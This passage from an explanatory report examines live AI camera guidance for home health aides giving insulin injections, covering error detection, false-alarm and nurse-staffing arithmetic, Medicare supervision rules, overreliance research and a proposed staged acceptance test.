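| Wrong pen | Yes | The label shows the name of the insulin, if the aide turns it towards the camera |
| Wrong dose on the dial | Yes, if the window is clear | The system can compare the number with the nurse's order |
| Needle cap left on | Yes | The cap covers the needle throughout the injection |
| Priming skipped | Usually | The aide never presses the plunger with the needle in the air |
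| Needle withdrawn too soon | Sometimes | The aide's hand or the patient's clothing may hide the needle |
| Sterile needle touched out of view | No | The needle looks the same afterwards |
| Yesterday's needle left on the pen | Only if the system expects to see a new one fitted | A used needle can look new |
| Insulin spoiled by heat | Usually not | It may look normal |

The hardest of these mistakes to detect is someone touching the needle out of the camera's view. A finger might brush the tip while the aide looks up at the patient, turning the head-mounted camera away from the needle. In HealthTech's *Pair Video and AI to Reduce Medical Errors* (2025), Michaelsen says of medication cameras that the system can't recognize what the hands did if the camera can't capture them. A camera with a wider view might help. Otherwise, the system could prompt the aide to fit a new needle whenever the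 exposed one is out of view for more than a moment. This would waste some needles but avoid relying on a guess about whether the needle was touched.

Missed and double doses are common among older people with diabetes, according to *Ageing well with diabetes*. An injection pen that logs doses can reveal an earlier injection without a camera, but it records each dose too late to prevent an error in that dose.

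### How many alarms are real, and how many come in time

When errors are rare, most of a system's alarms can be false even if its miss rate and false alarm rate are both low. Suppose, for illustration, that aides give 1,000 injections and 20 of them contain a dangerous error. A system that misses 10% of the dangerous errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other injections would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

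In 1,000 injections, 20 of which contain a dangerous error, the AI catches 18 of the errors and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 correct injections. An aide who hears one of these 67 alarms therefore has a 27% chance of having made a dangerous error. An aide who injects once a day would hear an alarm about every two weeks and a real one about every eight weeks.

The next table keeps the 20 errors but changes the two rates. The middle row uses the false alarm rate from the intensive care room, and the last row uses both rates from the vial-swap study.

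| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 10% | 16% | 18 | 157 | 10% |
| 0.4% | 1.2% | about 20 | 12 | 63% |

Even at the excellent rates of the vial-swap study, more than a third of the alarms would be false. That share also depends on how often aides make dangerous errors. If they made only 2 in 1,000 injections, a system that missed 10% of errors and flagged 5% of correct injections would still raise about 50 false alarms, and only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Better training for aides therefore makes patients safer but also makes each alarm less likely to be real.

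A false alarm before the injection may take only a few seconds to check, while a missed overdose could put the patient in hospital. Accepting many false alarms for each real one is therefore reasonable, as long as the aide keeps checking them.

An error also counts as caught in the miss rate even if the alarm comes too late to prevent it. Pressing the plunger can't be undone. Suppose 6 of the 18 real alarms sound after that. Then 8 of the 20 errors reach the patient, the 2 the system missed and the 6 it caught too late. That is 40% of the errors, although the miss rate is still 10%. A late alarm is still useful because someone can watch for low glucose and treat it.

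How many alarms come too late depends on how much time passes between the error and the injection. In the operating rooms of the Washington study, clinicians took an average of 9.9 seconds from picking up a syringe to giving the drug, and sometimes only 2 seconds. The vial-swap software analyzed an image in less than 0.025 seconds, so it could have warned them in time if it recognized the drug immediately. Feldman and colleagues' system could take more than ten seconds after an action ended to raise an alarm, including the wait for the next check.

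An aide at home can take longer than a clinician in an operating room. Even a slow system may have time to catch a wrong dose before the injection if the aide dials the dose, shows the dose window to the camera and then chooses the injection site. It may be too late if the aide chooses the site first and dials the dose last. An agency could therefore prevent some errors by changing the order of the steps, without improving the software.

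## Stepping in, calling a nurse and following up

Even a timely alarm prevents an error only if somebody acts on it. Besides monitoring the task, the delegating nurse has to be available, take over if necessary, follow up with the patient and make sure the task is documented.

If an aide carries on with an insulin injection after a live AI system warns them to stop, the system can only repeat the warning or call someone. An insulin pen that stayed locked until the system confirmed the dose would physically prevent the injection, but it would also block a correct dose whenever the system misread the dial.

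### What a nurse on call can and cannot do

An on-call nurse can use clinical judgment and has the authority to act on it. If the system has told the aide to wait because the patient is vomiting, the nurse can ask the patient what she has kept down, phone the prescriber and decide whether the aide should inject. The nurse can also withdraw the delegation or arrange for a colleague to visit.

A nurse on video can't feel the patient's abdomen for lumps, steady a shaking arm or put sugar in the patient's mouth. A nurse in the room who sees an aide about to inject 18 units instead of 8 can put a hand over the pen. A nurse on video can only repeat the software's instruction to stop, although an aide may be quicker to obey a nurse they know. A remote nurse can direct the task but can't take it over, so the agency also needs someone who can reach the patient.

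In an emergency, that will usually be an ambulance crew. Ambulances in the United States take about 7 minutes to arrive on average and 13 minutes in rural areas, according to *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (Jin, Haroon and colleagues, 2025). In nearly 10% of rural cases, they take almost 30 minutes.

The same researchers built a system called TeleEMS to help during that wait. A bystander's phone sends live video to the emergency dispatcher and to the crew in the ambulance, who can speak to the bystander directly. AI software picks out symptoms from the conversation and estimates the patient's heart rate from slight color changes in the face. It also suggests treatments to the crew, who decide what to tell the bystander.

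The language model that Jin and colleagues trained for the symptoms matched the reference answers exactly 89% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. The researchers drew most of their test cases from past emergency records, so the results don't show that patients fare better. But the same division of work would suit home care. When the on-call nurse joins, the software could already show the order, the meter and the dose window, so the nurse doesn't spend the first minute asking about them.

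### How long the aide waits

A nurse on call also has to be free to answer. Suppose an agency's 40 aides together do 80 tasks an hour. The guidance system raises an alarm in 6.7% of tasks, as in the earlier example of 67 alarms per 1,000 injections. Every alarm goes to one on-call nurse, and a call lasts 6 minutes on average.

- calls per hour = 80 × 0.067 = about 5.4
- time on calls = 5.4 × 6 = about 32 minutes an hour, or 54% of the nurse's time

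The nurse seems to have plenty of time to spare. But calls arrive at random and some last much longer than others, so an aide often calls while the nurse is talking to someone else. If both the gaps between calls and the lengths of calls follow the usual random pattern in queueing theory (an exponential distribution), the average wait is:

- average call length × share of time busy ÷ share of time free = 6 × 0.54 ÷ 0.46 = about 7 minutes

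Just under half of the aides reach a nurse immediately, and about a quarter wait more than ten minutes. Only 27% of the calls involve a dangerous error, and unless the system can identify those calls, they wait in the same queue as the false alarms.

The wait's effect on the patient depends on when the alarm sounds. Before the needle goes in, the aide can put the pen down, and a seven-minute wait usually does no more than delay the patient's breakfast. While the needle is in the skin, the aide has only seconds, so the nurse will almost certainly join too late to help. After an overdose, glucose usually takes a while to fall, but if the patient already shows signs of low glucose, the aide should treat it without waiting for the nurse.

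The agency could shorten the wait in several ways. The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps the other assumptions.

| Arrangement | Share of time each nurse is on calls | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse, as above | 54% | 7 minutes |
| Calls last 4 minutes instead of 6 | 36% | 2 minutes |
| Miss and false alarm rates from the vial-swap study | 25% | 2 minutes |
| Two nurses share the calls | 27% | 30 seconds |
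| One nurse, twice as many tasks an hour | More calls than the nurse can answer | Grows until the rush ends |

The last row shows a realistic risk because many patients need insulin before breakfast. If the number of tasks doubled between seven and nine in the morning, the nurse would receive almost 11 calls an hour and could answer only 10. An agency that staffed for the daily average would have too few nurses when aides give the most insulin.

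Having two nurses works best, but each would spend almost three-quarters of the time waiting for a call. A manager would be tempted to give them other work, which would make them less available. Several agencies could instead share a larger group of on-call nurses through an outside company. This would keep the nurses busier without making aides wait longer, but the nurses would know less about each patient.

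*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional hospital nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. A virtual nurse "whose name and location she never knows" interrupts her to send her to another patient. She can use her own training to assess that patient, but an aide in a patient's home would be relying on the judgment of a stranger who might never have heard of the patient before the call.

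CMS, which runs Medicare, has also questioned outsourcing in remote patient monitoring, where medical practices track readings such as blood pressure from patients' homes. In July 2026, it proposed to pay for this work only when the practice's own clinical staff do it (Physicians Practice, 2026, *CMS proposes to end Medicare payment for outsourced remote monitoring*). In November, it went ahead with restrictions but decided against imposing them immediately (Landi, 2026, *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027*). The restrictions don't cover the supervision of aides, but an agency planning to outsource its on-call nursing should watch for similar ones.

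### Medicare's rule on supervision by video

Medicare already accepts some supervision from a distance. It pays for certain services by a doctor's staff only if the doctor or another practitioner provides "direct supervision". This payment rule applies to medical practices and outpatient clinics, not to nurse delegation in the home, but it is a useful comparison because it defines what a supervisor has to do while someone else performs the task.

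A supervisor can provide direct supervision from outside the room. For hospital outpatients, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires someone "immediately available to furnish assistance and direction" throughout the procedure. Medicare began letting supervisors do this by video during the COVID-19 pandemic and made the change permanent on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The link must carry live sound and video, according to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025), so an ordinary phone call isn't enough.

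Brown, Lizza and Wiley, lawyers writing about the earlier temporary rule, explain that a virtual supervisor must be ready to join by video but doesn't have to watch the service as it happens. Having an AI supervise with a nurse on call would be similar, except that the AI would also watch, which Medicare doesn't require. But it would be hard to call the nurse immediately available when aides wait seven minutes on average.

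Software could meet part of the definition, since it is available throughout the task and can give directions, but it doesn't qualify as the supervisor. The current regulation, reprinted in DecisionHealth's *Virtual direct supervision still an option if telehealth waivers end*, requires supervision by "the physician (or other practitioner)" and treats video as that person's means of being present. An ordinary registered nurse doesn't qualify either, because "other practitioner" refers to professionals, such as nurse practitioners, who can bill Medicare for their own services.

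Medicare's rule allowing supervision by video excludes operations whose fee includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care. For these, the physician must be on site to intervene quickly, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Medicare thus accepts video where a supervisor's advice is likely to be enough, but not where the patient may suddenly need the supervisor's hands-on help. Insulin injections mostly belong in the first group, provided the aide, or someone else in the room, can treat low glucose.

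### Supervisory visits to home health aides

The federal rule for home health aides relies much less on video. It is part of 42 CFR 484.80, which also covers the aides' competency evaluation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets two supervision schedules, depending on whether the patient also receives skilled care (nursing or therapy). A summary of Medicare's 2026 home health rule by HCAF, a Florida home care association, lists no change to either schedule.

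| Does the patient receive skilled care? | What the nurse must do | How often | Must the aide be there? | Is video allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Assess the aide's services | At least every 14 days | No | Rarely, and at most once in 60 days |
| Yes | Watch the aide at work | Once a year | Yes | No |
| No | Assess the quality of the aide's care | Every 60 days | No | No |
| No | Watch the aide at work | Every six months | Yes | No |

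For patients who receive skilled care, a therapist or another suitable professional may sometimes take the nurse's place. LeadingAge (2022), an association of care providers for older people, adds that an agency may use a video visit only in rare circumstances outside its control, which it must document in the patient's record. An agency therefore may not use video just to save a nurse the drive.

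Software meets none of these requirements, because each one calls for a nurse or another professional. The person who makes the 14-day assessment must also be familiar with the patient, the plan of care and the aide's written instructions. The video visit has to be a live conversation between the professional and the patient, so a complete recording of the aide's work would not count.

A guidance system could still affect how often nurses visit. When the supervising nurse notes a concern about an aide's services to a patient who receives skilled care, the nurse must visit to watch the aide at work. If any on-site visit confirms a deficiency, the aide must retrain and pass a new evaluation in that skill and all related ones. At an alarm rate of 6.7%, an aide who gives one injection a day would set off about two alarms a month, most of them false. The nurse would have to review the recordings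 to decide which alarms were real concerns. If the agency didn't allow time for this, evidence that an aide was unsafe could go unreviewed.

The regulation also requires aides to report changes in the patient's condition to a registered nurse or another suitable professional. An aide who tells only the guidance system that the patient seems confused has not met this requirement, unless the system passes the message on.

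### The case for watching every task

These schedules are also the best argument for AI supervision. The nurse can do the yearly observation with any of the aide's patients, and the task does not have to be an injection. In the insulin example, the nurse could meet the federal minimum without ever watching the aide use the pen in this patient's home.

Washington's rules for delegated insulin are stricter but still require only about five checks in the first year. An aide who injects once a day gives 365 injections that year, so even if the nurse watched one at every check, nobody would watch the other 360. If 2% of injections contained a dangerous error, as in the earlier example, there would be about seven errors in the year, and the nurse would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing one. A camera system that caught only 15% of these errors would catch about one a year, and one that caught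 90% would catch six or seven, though some of its warnings would come too late.

Many nurses visit more often than the minimum, and aides can phone them between visits. But an absent nurse will miss any error the aide doesn't notice. Aides are also likely to take more care when a nurse is watching, so the injections a nurse sees may not be typical. Even a mediocre AI system could improve on the supervision patients often receive at home, provided its false alarms don't lead aides to ignore it.

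This argument supports adding a camera to the nurse's visits more than replacing the visits with one. Federal rules also require supervision to ensure that aides communicate openly with the patient and family, report changes in the patient's condition and respect the patient's rights. The aide doesn't have to be present for the regular assessments, so the patient can speak to the nurse alone. A patient may tell a visiting nurse that the aide is rough or hurried, but is unlikely to mention it in front of a camera on the aide's head.

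### Harm that appears after the visit

Low blood sugar often develops after the aide has gone. Fast-acting insulin usually peaks one to three hours after the injection, and long-acting insulin works for about a day. Suppose the aide gives the correct dose at 8:00 and leaves at 8:20. The patient promises to finish her breakfast but leaves most of it. By 10:30 her glucose is dangerously low, and the aide has taken the smart glasses to another patient's home.

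A system that watches only the injection would record this visit as a success. Following up requires other tools, such as a glucose sensor that alerts the on-call nurse, or a phone call later in the morning. Software could phone every patient after every injection, which few nurses have time to do. These calls might be among its most useful functions, because they need no camera and cost little.

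A patient who doesn't answer may be in the garden or unconscious on the floor, and one with low glucose who does answer may be too confused to describe her symptoms. The agency therefore needs a rule for when to send help and who should go, such as calling a neighbor after two unanswered calls and an ambulance if the neighbor can't get in. Each of these calls also adds to the on-call nurse's work, which the staffing example left out.

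The nurse must also evaluate the results over a longer period. If readings fall slowly over a month, the patient may need less insulin, even if every injection was correct. The nurse would then ask the prescriber whether to change the dose.

### Oxevision and the checks that staff skipped

British mental health wards have already used cameras alongside staff checks. One system, Oxevision, measures patients' vital signs without contact and alerts staff to certain events. Two inquests examined cases where staff relied on it instead of looking at the patient.

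In July 2022, Morgan-Rose Hart, who was 18 and at high risk of self-harm, was a patient on a ward in Essex. Oxevision raised an alert if a patient spent more than three minutes in the bathroom, and staff then had to check in person. One afternoon the alert went off as intended, but somebody reset it without checking on her. Staff found her unresponsive about 50 minutes later, and she died the following week.

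In *Morgan-Rose Hart*, the coroner, Hayes (2023), reports that staff tried several times to take Hart's vital signs through Oxevision, although the display showed that she was in the bathroom. Nobody had checked on her in person for more than two hours, and staff had falsified entries in her observation record. The jury found that neglect contributed to her death. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Morgan-Rose Hart*, a barristers' account of the inquest, staff made most observations through Oxevision, against the hospital trust's policy, and most staff had not been trained to use it.

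The law firm Ison Harrison describes a similar case, that of Nicholas Markham, who died in April 2024. Staff used Oxevision in place of face-to-face checks overnight, and the final observation recorded him as "asleep" when he had already died. The system doesn't sound an alarm when a patient stops breathing, and the coroner found that some staff had misunderstood its purpose. The coroner concluded that Markham died of natural causes and that earlier intervention would not have saved him.

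Inquests examine only deaths, so these cases can't show how often Oxevision has brought help in time, or whether wards are safer with it. They do show that good detection isn't enough, since Hart died even though the system detected the danger and staff were close enough to reach her quickly. A home-care nurse may be an hour's drive away, which gives an agency a stronger reason to replace a visit with a camera.

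An agency could make alarms harder to dismiss. If the system warns that the dose is wrong, it could keep the alarm active until it has a new, clear picture of the dose window. If the aide injects anyway, the system could alert the on-call nurse immediately. The nurse would then know to check on the patient, though neither measure would physically stop the aide.

### Making the record

The Essex inquest also shows that video can expose a false record. Nurses in charge had signed off observation sheets that recorded no therapeutic contact with patients. Only security camera footage proved that entries about Hart were untrue. The trust never established who had reset the alert, partly because staff borrowed one another's security passes.

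For an insulin injection, a guidance system could draft the aide's record from what it observed. The aide would have less to write, and the nurse could check each entry against a picture. The system would also need to confirm who was wearing the camera, because a record under the wrong aide's name would mislead the nurse about whose work needs attention.

The software could also introduce its own errors. If a thumb covered the dose window, the software might enter 8 units because the plan calls for 8. It should instead mark the dose as "not seen" and ask the aide to enter it. The aide still has to read the draft before signing it. If the software copies yesterday's injection site and the aide doesn't notice, tomorrow's aide may inject into the same spot again.

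## Testing the system and the worker together

A model can be more accurate than the people it advises and still not improve their accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% on diagnostic cases when it worked alone. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

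An aide who gives insulin under live AI guidance could lose its benefit in similar ways. The aide might ignore a correct warning, follow a wrong instruction, or check less carefully because the system is checking too. The number of dangerous errors that reach patients depends on all of these:

- errors reaching patients = aides' own errors × (1 − share caught in time × share of those alarms heeded) + wrong instructions × share followed

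In the earlier example, aides make 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 injections, and the system detects 12 of them (60%) in time. If aides heed three-quarters of those alarms, 11 errors still reach patients. If the system also gives five wrong instructions and aides follow four of them, the total rises to 15, which is still fewer than 20. But if aides come to depend on the system and make 30 errors of their own instead of 20, the total rises to about 20, no better than without the system. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

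### Following wrong instructions

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, or no longer checking because it is there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the related term "automation bias". It reports that people in aviation and monitoring tasks have acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems that a system failed to flag. An aide could therefore follow a wrong instruction or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

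Researchers can measure overreliance by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. Experience gave only partial protection, as very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

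Intensive care doctors did much better in the simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The 38 doctors each examined six simulated patients and chose doses of two treatments, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including those on which they asked for a senior opinion. But they also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

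The errors in that experiment were easier to catch because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they had to commit to their own dose before seeing the AI's. The researchers also asked them directly whether they would stop the recommendation. An agency could copy the commitment step by having the aide read the dose aloud from the nurse's written order before the guidance system gives one.

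Wrong AI predictions can mislead nurses too. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who judged from patient data whether an emergency was developing. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100% on the researchers' measure. Some participants also saw notes on the relevant data, which did not support the wrong prediction, but the notes had very little effect compared with the prediction itself, which appeared as a solid red bar.

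Explanations can also do harm. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Having the system explain why it recommends 18 units would therefore be a poor safeguard.

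All of these people were making judgments, whereas an aide mostly follows a procedure. Studies of augmented reality (AR), which overlays information on the wearer's view, are closer to the aide's situation. Warden (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested headset cues that helped people find objects. For one group, the cues were wrong in 17% of trials. The most effective cue was also the one people most often followed without looking carefully for themselves. In a study of 32 people, *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) found more overreliance when the AI's advice appeared within the scene than when it appeared on a flat map. An aide might likewise be too quick to trust a green tick displayed beside the dose window.

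In the user study for *RegulAR*, 12 people cooked eggs and made candles with AR guidance. A comparison system that kept no explicit record of completed steps repeatedly told one participant to add milk that was already in the mixture, which eventually became too thin. In a nursing task, the equivalent mistake would be a second insulin injection.

People who know the task can often recover from the system's mistakes. *Pro²Assist*, another live guidance system, told some users that a step was finished while they were still doing it. One was still scooping peanut butter and wanted more. These users relied on their own sense of where they were in the task. An aide can likewise see that the needle isn't on yet, though a wrong dose is harder to notice.

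### Ignoring correct warnings

People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this more common than following incorrect advice, both among members of the public and among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets followed incorrect advice less often than the public did (3.9% against 9.0%), but whatever made them more careful did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. Training aides to be skeptical of the system could therefore leave them as likely as before to ignore a real alarm.

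False alarms give aides a good reason to ignore alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the *RegulAR* logs, the comparison system caught 12 of 18 skipped steps but raised 45 false alarms, so nearly four in five of its skipped-step alarms were wrong. Two participants found its rapid, repeated suggestions distracting. The version with a map of the task caught 16 of 21 skipped steps and raised only five false alarms. Each session lasted about an hour, too short to show how people respond after months of false alarms.

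*From Seeing to Acting* recommends measuring missed, premature, late and unnecessary interventions separately, as well as how often users override the system. An agency should also separate overrides of real alarms from overrides of false ones, because an aide who correctly dismisses nine false alarms and heeds one real one has the same override rate as an aide who dismisses nine out of ten alarms at random.

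### Looking away from the patient

Even correct guidance can draw attention away from the patient. *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Duke University with people giving chest compressions to a mannequin while a headset displayed the depth and rate of the compressions. The researchers told participants to monitor the victim and respond to anything unusual. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit.

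The researchers recruited 36 people and analyzed data from 30, each of whom faced both emergencies. In 24 of the 60 trials, the participant showed poor awareness. In most of these 24, the participant failed to perceive the emergency properly, but in five the participant saw it and then misunderstood it or responded badly. One participant saw the blood, didn't know what had happened and carried on with the compressions.

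In the 21 seconds before the emergency, the share of viewing time spent on the virtual display was about 19 percentage points higher among participants who showed poor awareness than among the others. The study had no group without the headset, so it can't show that the display caused the lapses. Chest compressions are also far more strenuous than giving an injection, so the results may not apply to injections.

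Other research does suggest that displays can have this effect. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of how clinicians miss things in plain view, cites a study in which pilots with head-mounted displays followed their flight path more accurately but were more likely to miss critical, unexpected events. An aide waiting for confirmation of the dose could similarly fail to notice that the patient has started to sweat.

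### Gaining or losing skill

Guidance may teach people a task or make them dependent on help. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), Bellos, Li and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating both the AI and the person using it. The framework measures success, errors, time and later performance without help. It also counts errors that nobody noticed during the task, which show whether the person was relying on the AI to catch mistakes.

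The researchers tried the framework with 12 participants, who made tea and two snacks and applied a tourniquet. The participants did each task without instructions, with paper instructions and with an AI agent in an AR headset, in varying order. The table gives the results for first attempts.

| Help on the first attempt | Attempts that succeeded | Steps with an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
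| None | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI guidance | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

The AI group succeeded far more often than the paper group, but made errors in nearly as many steps. These percentages probably come from a small number of attempts, since the paper group's success rate, 28.57%, is what two successes in seven attempts would give. Participants who had started with the AI later succeeded without help 67% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had started with paper. This suggests that the guidance taught them something, although repeating the task must have helped too.

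By contrast, *From Following to Understanding* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that step-by-step AR guidance may leave people less able to detect earlier mistakes and remember what they did.

The best evidence on long-term use comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used such a system. The seven less experienced ones found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, performance was about the same before AI use and after its removal. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant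 change at any point.

In an earlier study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study compared two periods, so another change between them may explain the drop. The Norwegian trial is more reassuring, but its uncertainty range still includes a moderate loss of skill. An agency should therefore measure its aides' unaided skill instead of assuming that guidance will preserve it.

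### The acceptance test

An agency can't learn any of this by asking its staff whether the guidance helps, because their confidence can be badly mistaken. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. In an Osaka trial that analyzed data from 105 home-visit nurses, AI raised the nurses' confidence, but the researchers did not measure whether their decisions were correct.

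The test proposed here starts in a simulated home, where mistakes can't hurt anyone, and moves to patients only after the aides and the system have passed together. The agency should set its limits before each stage. If it changes the system after a failure, it should start the test over, because fixing one fault can introduce another.

| Stage | What to measure | What should stop the trial |
|---|---|---|
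| Simulation with planted errors | Missed errors, late alarms, false alarms, ignored alarms and overlooked changes in the patient | The miss rate for any dangerous error exceeds its limit, or aides overlook the patient more often with guidance than without |
| Planted wrong instructions | Wrong instructions followed, correct ones refused, calls to the nurse | Too many aides inject a dose that contradicts the written order |
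| Cut connections | Time until the aide notices, and whether the aide finishes or stops safely | An aide takes silence for approval and injects a wrong dose |
| Silent running beside a nurse | False alarms per visit, and errors that the system missed | The log contains an instruction that could have caused serious harm, or far more false alarms than in simulation |
| Limited use with a nurse watching | Interventions by the nurse, ignored alarms, low glucose, patients' complaints | An aide starts to give a wrong dose on the system's instruction, or nurses have to step in more often than without guidance |
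| Continued audit | Errors in randomly chosen recordings, near misses, overrides and unaided skill | Aides stop responding to real alarms, unaided skill falls below its starting level, or the maker changes the model without a new test |

For the planted errors, the agency needs both actors and ordinary aides. Actors can skip priming or dial a wrong dose on purpose to test whether the system detects the error. Only aides who don't know about the error can show whether an alarm changes what they do. For these aides, the tester might swap the labels on two practice pens before they arrive, or have an actor playing the patient become confused halfway through.

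In the Duke study, participants' awareness improved from one trial to the next, so an aide's response to the first surprise is the most informative. Planted surprises also have to be believable. The researchers had to drop a third emergency, the arrival of a virtual ambulance, because most participants thought the siren meant the trial was over.

Wrong instructions should be rare and should follow a run of correct ones, so that aides have some reason to trust the system. Festor and colleagues always began with a safe recommendation. If every third instruction is wrong, aides will become suspicious and the test will underestimate overreliance. Some errors should be subtle, such as 10 units instead of 8, because aides will question 80 units more readily. This stage tests how well the guidance and the agency's aides work together, whereas a competency validation determines whether one aide may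 do the task.

Besides cutting the connection, testers should freeze the picture or delay the sound by 20 seconds. A frozen system is more dangerous than a blank screen because it looks as if it is working and has found nothing wrong. If aides fail this stage, the maker could require them to wait for the system's spoken confirmation before each injection, so that they never take silence as approval.

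During silent running, a nurse supervises real injections in the room while the system logs what it would have told the aide. Most injections are correct, so the agency can quickly measure a realistic false alarm rate. Measuring how often the system misses dangerous errors takes much longer. If 2% of injections contained such an error, the agency would need about 15,000 injections to see 300. The nurse will also miss some errors, so a second nurse should review the recordings and compare them with the pen's dose log, if it has one.

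Limited use is the first time aides hear the guidance while caring for real patients. The agency should start with a few stable patients and have the nurse in the room, close enough to stop the injection. *From Seeing to Acting* suggests that when an aide repeatedly ignores a warning, the system should change how it delivers the warning, ask for explicit confirmation or contact a human. The trial should check that these responses work before the nurse moves to a video link.

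The audit continues for as long as the agency uses the system. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of safe AI use at the bedside, recommends tracking near misses, overrides and signs of alarm fatigue, and letting nurses report faults without fear for their jobs. Aides need the same protection. A nurse should review some recordings in which no alarm sounded, since missed errors will be among them. The aides' periodic checks with the guidance switched off would give the agency the same before-and-after comparison as the Norwegian trial.

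### How many planted errors are enough

A system that catches every planted error may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *p*, its chance of catching all *n* planted errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- for small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3

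If the agency plants 30 errors and the system misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no misses, or more if the system misses one or two.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| 5% or more | 60 | 95 | 126 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 474 | 630 |

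These numbers apply to each type of error separately, because catching 300 wrong doses does not show whether the system will catch skipped priming. The errors must also vary as they would in practice, so the agency should use different pens, hands, rooms and lighting. Filming the same pen 300 times under the same lamp is closer to one test than to 300.

A test that allows no misses will fail many good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would still miss at least one of 300 errors about 78% of the time. The agency could plan a larger test that allows two misses, but it must decide this beforehand. If it keeps adding errors to the test after each miss until the result looks acceptable, the bound no longer holds.

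Actors can supply most of the 300 errors for testing detection. Aides' responses are harder to test, because an aide who has met several planted errors will be looking for the next one. A better test would give each of 60 aides one wrong dose instruction. If all 60 refuse it, probably fewer than 5% of similar aides would follow it.

By the same calculation, the Australian home-nursing aides' clean record over 714 visits rules out only incident rates above about 0.42%.

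### Comparing the system with real supervision

Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on how many errors reach patients now, so the fair comparison is with the visits, calls and checks that nurses actually carry out. An agency that uses an ideal nurse who watches every injection as its standard may reject a system that would make patients safer. It may also credit the AI with benefits that a phone call to a nurse would provide, if it compares the system with an aide who has no support.

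The agency first has to find out how supervision works in practice. Its policy may call for a nurse to be available by phone and to visit every 90 days, but the agency can check call logs to see how long aides wait and visit records to see whether nurses came on time. Someone should also check whether the nurse watched an injection during the visit or only talked to the aide. In simulation, testers can plant the same errors with a nurse in the room, a nurse on the phone or the AI supervising, and count how many are still uncorrected when the aide injects the practice pad.

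The comparison in patients' homes should randomly assign aides to either the usual supervision or the same supervision plus live guidance. Testing whether the AI can replace any of the nurse's checks would need a further comparison, with those checks removed. Aides in every group should wear the camera, because being recorded may make them more careful. The system would run silently for aides without guidance. Nurses could then score all the recordings with the sound off and any overlays removed, without knowing which aides had guidance.

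If the silent system detects a probable overdose, the agency should have it alert a nurse immediately after the injection, which protects the patient without changing the count of errors. The trial should also record episodes of low glucose, emergency visits and problems that aides report to the nurse, because fewer dialing errors would not make up for aides no longer noticing that patients were unwell.

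Such a trial would be large but feasible. If 2% of injections given under the usual supervision contain a dangerous error and guidance halves that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 injections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 26 aides per group, each giving one injection a day, would reach that number in 90 days. In practice the trial would need more aides, because a few careless ones may account for most of the errors.

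Adding a group that uses a printed checklist would be worth the expense. In Bellos and colleagues' study, paper instructions alone cut the share of steps with an error from 39% to 18%, and with AI guidance it was 16%. Without that group, an agency could pay for cameras and software when a printed checklist would have given the same improvement.

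## Whether an AI can be accountable for care

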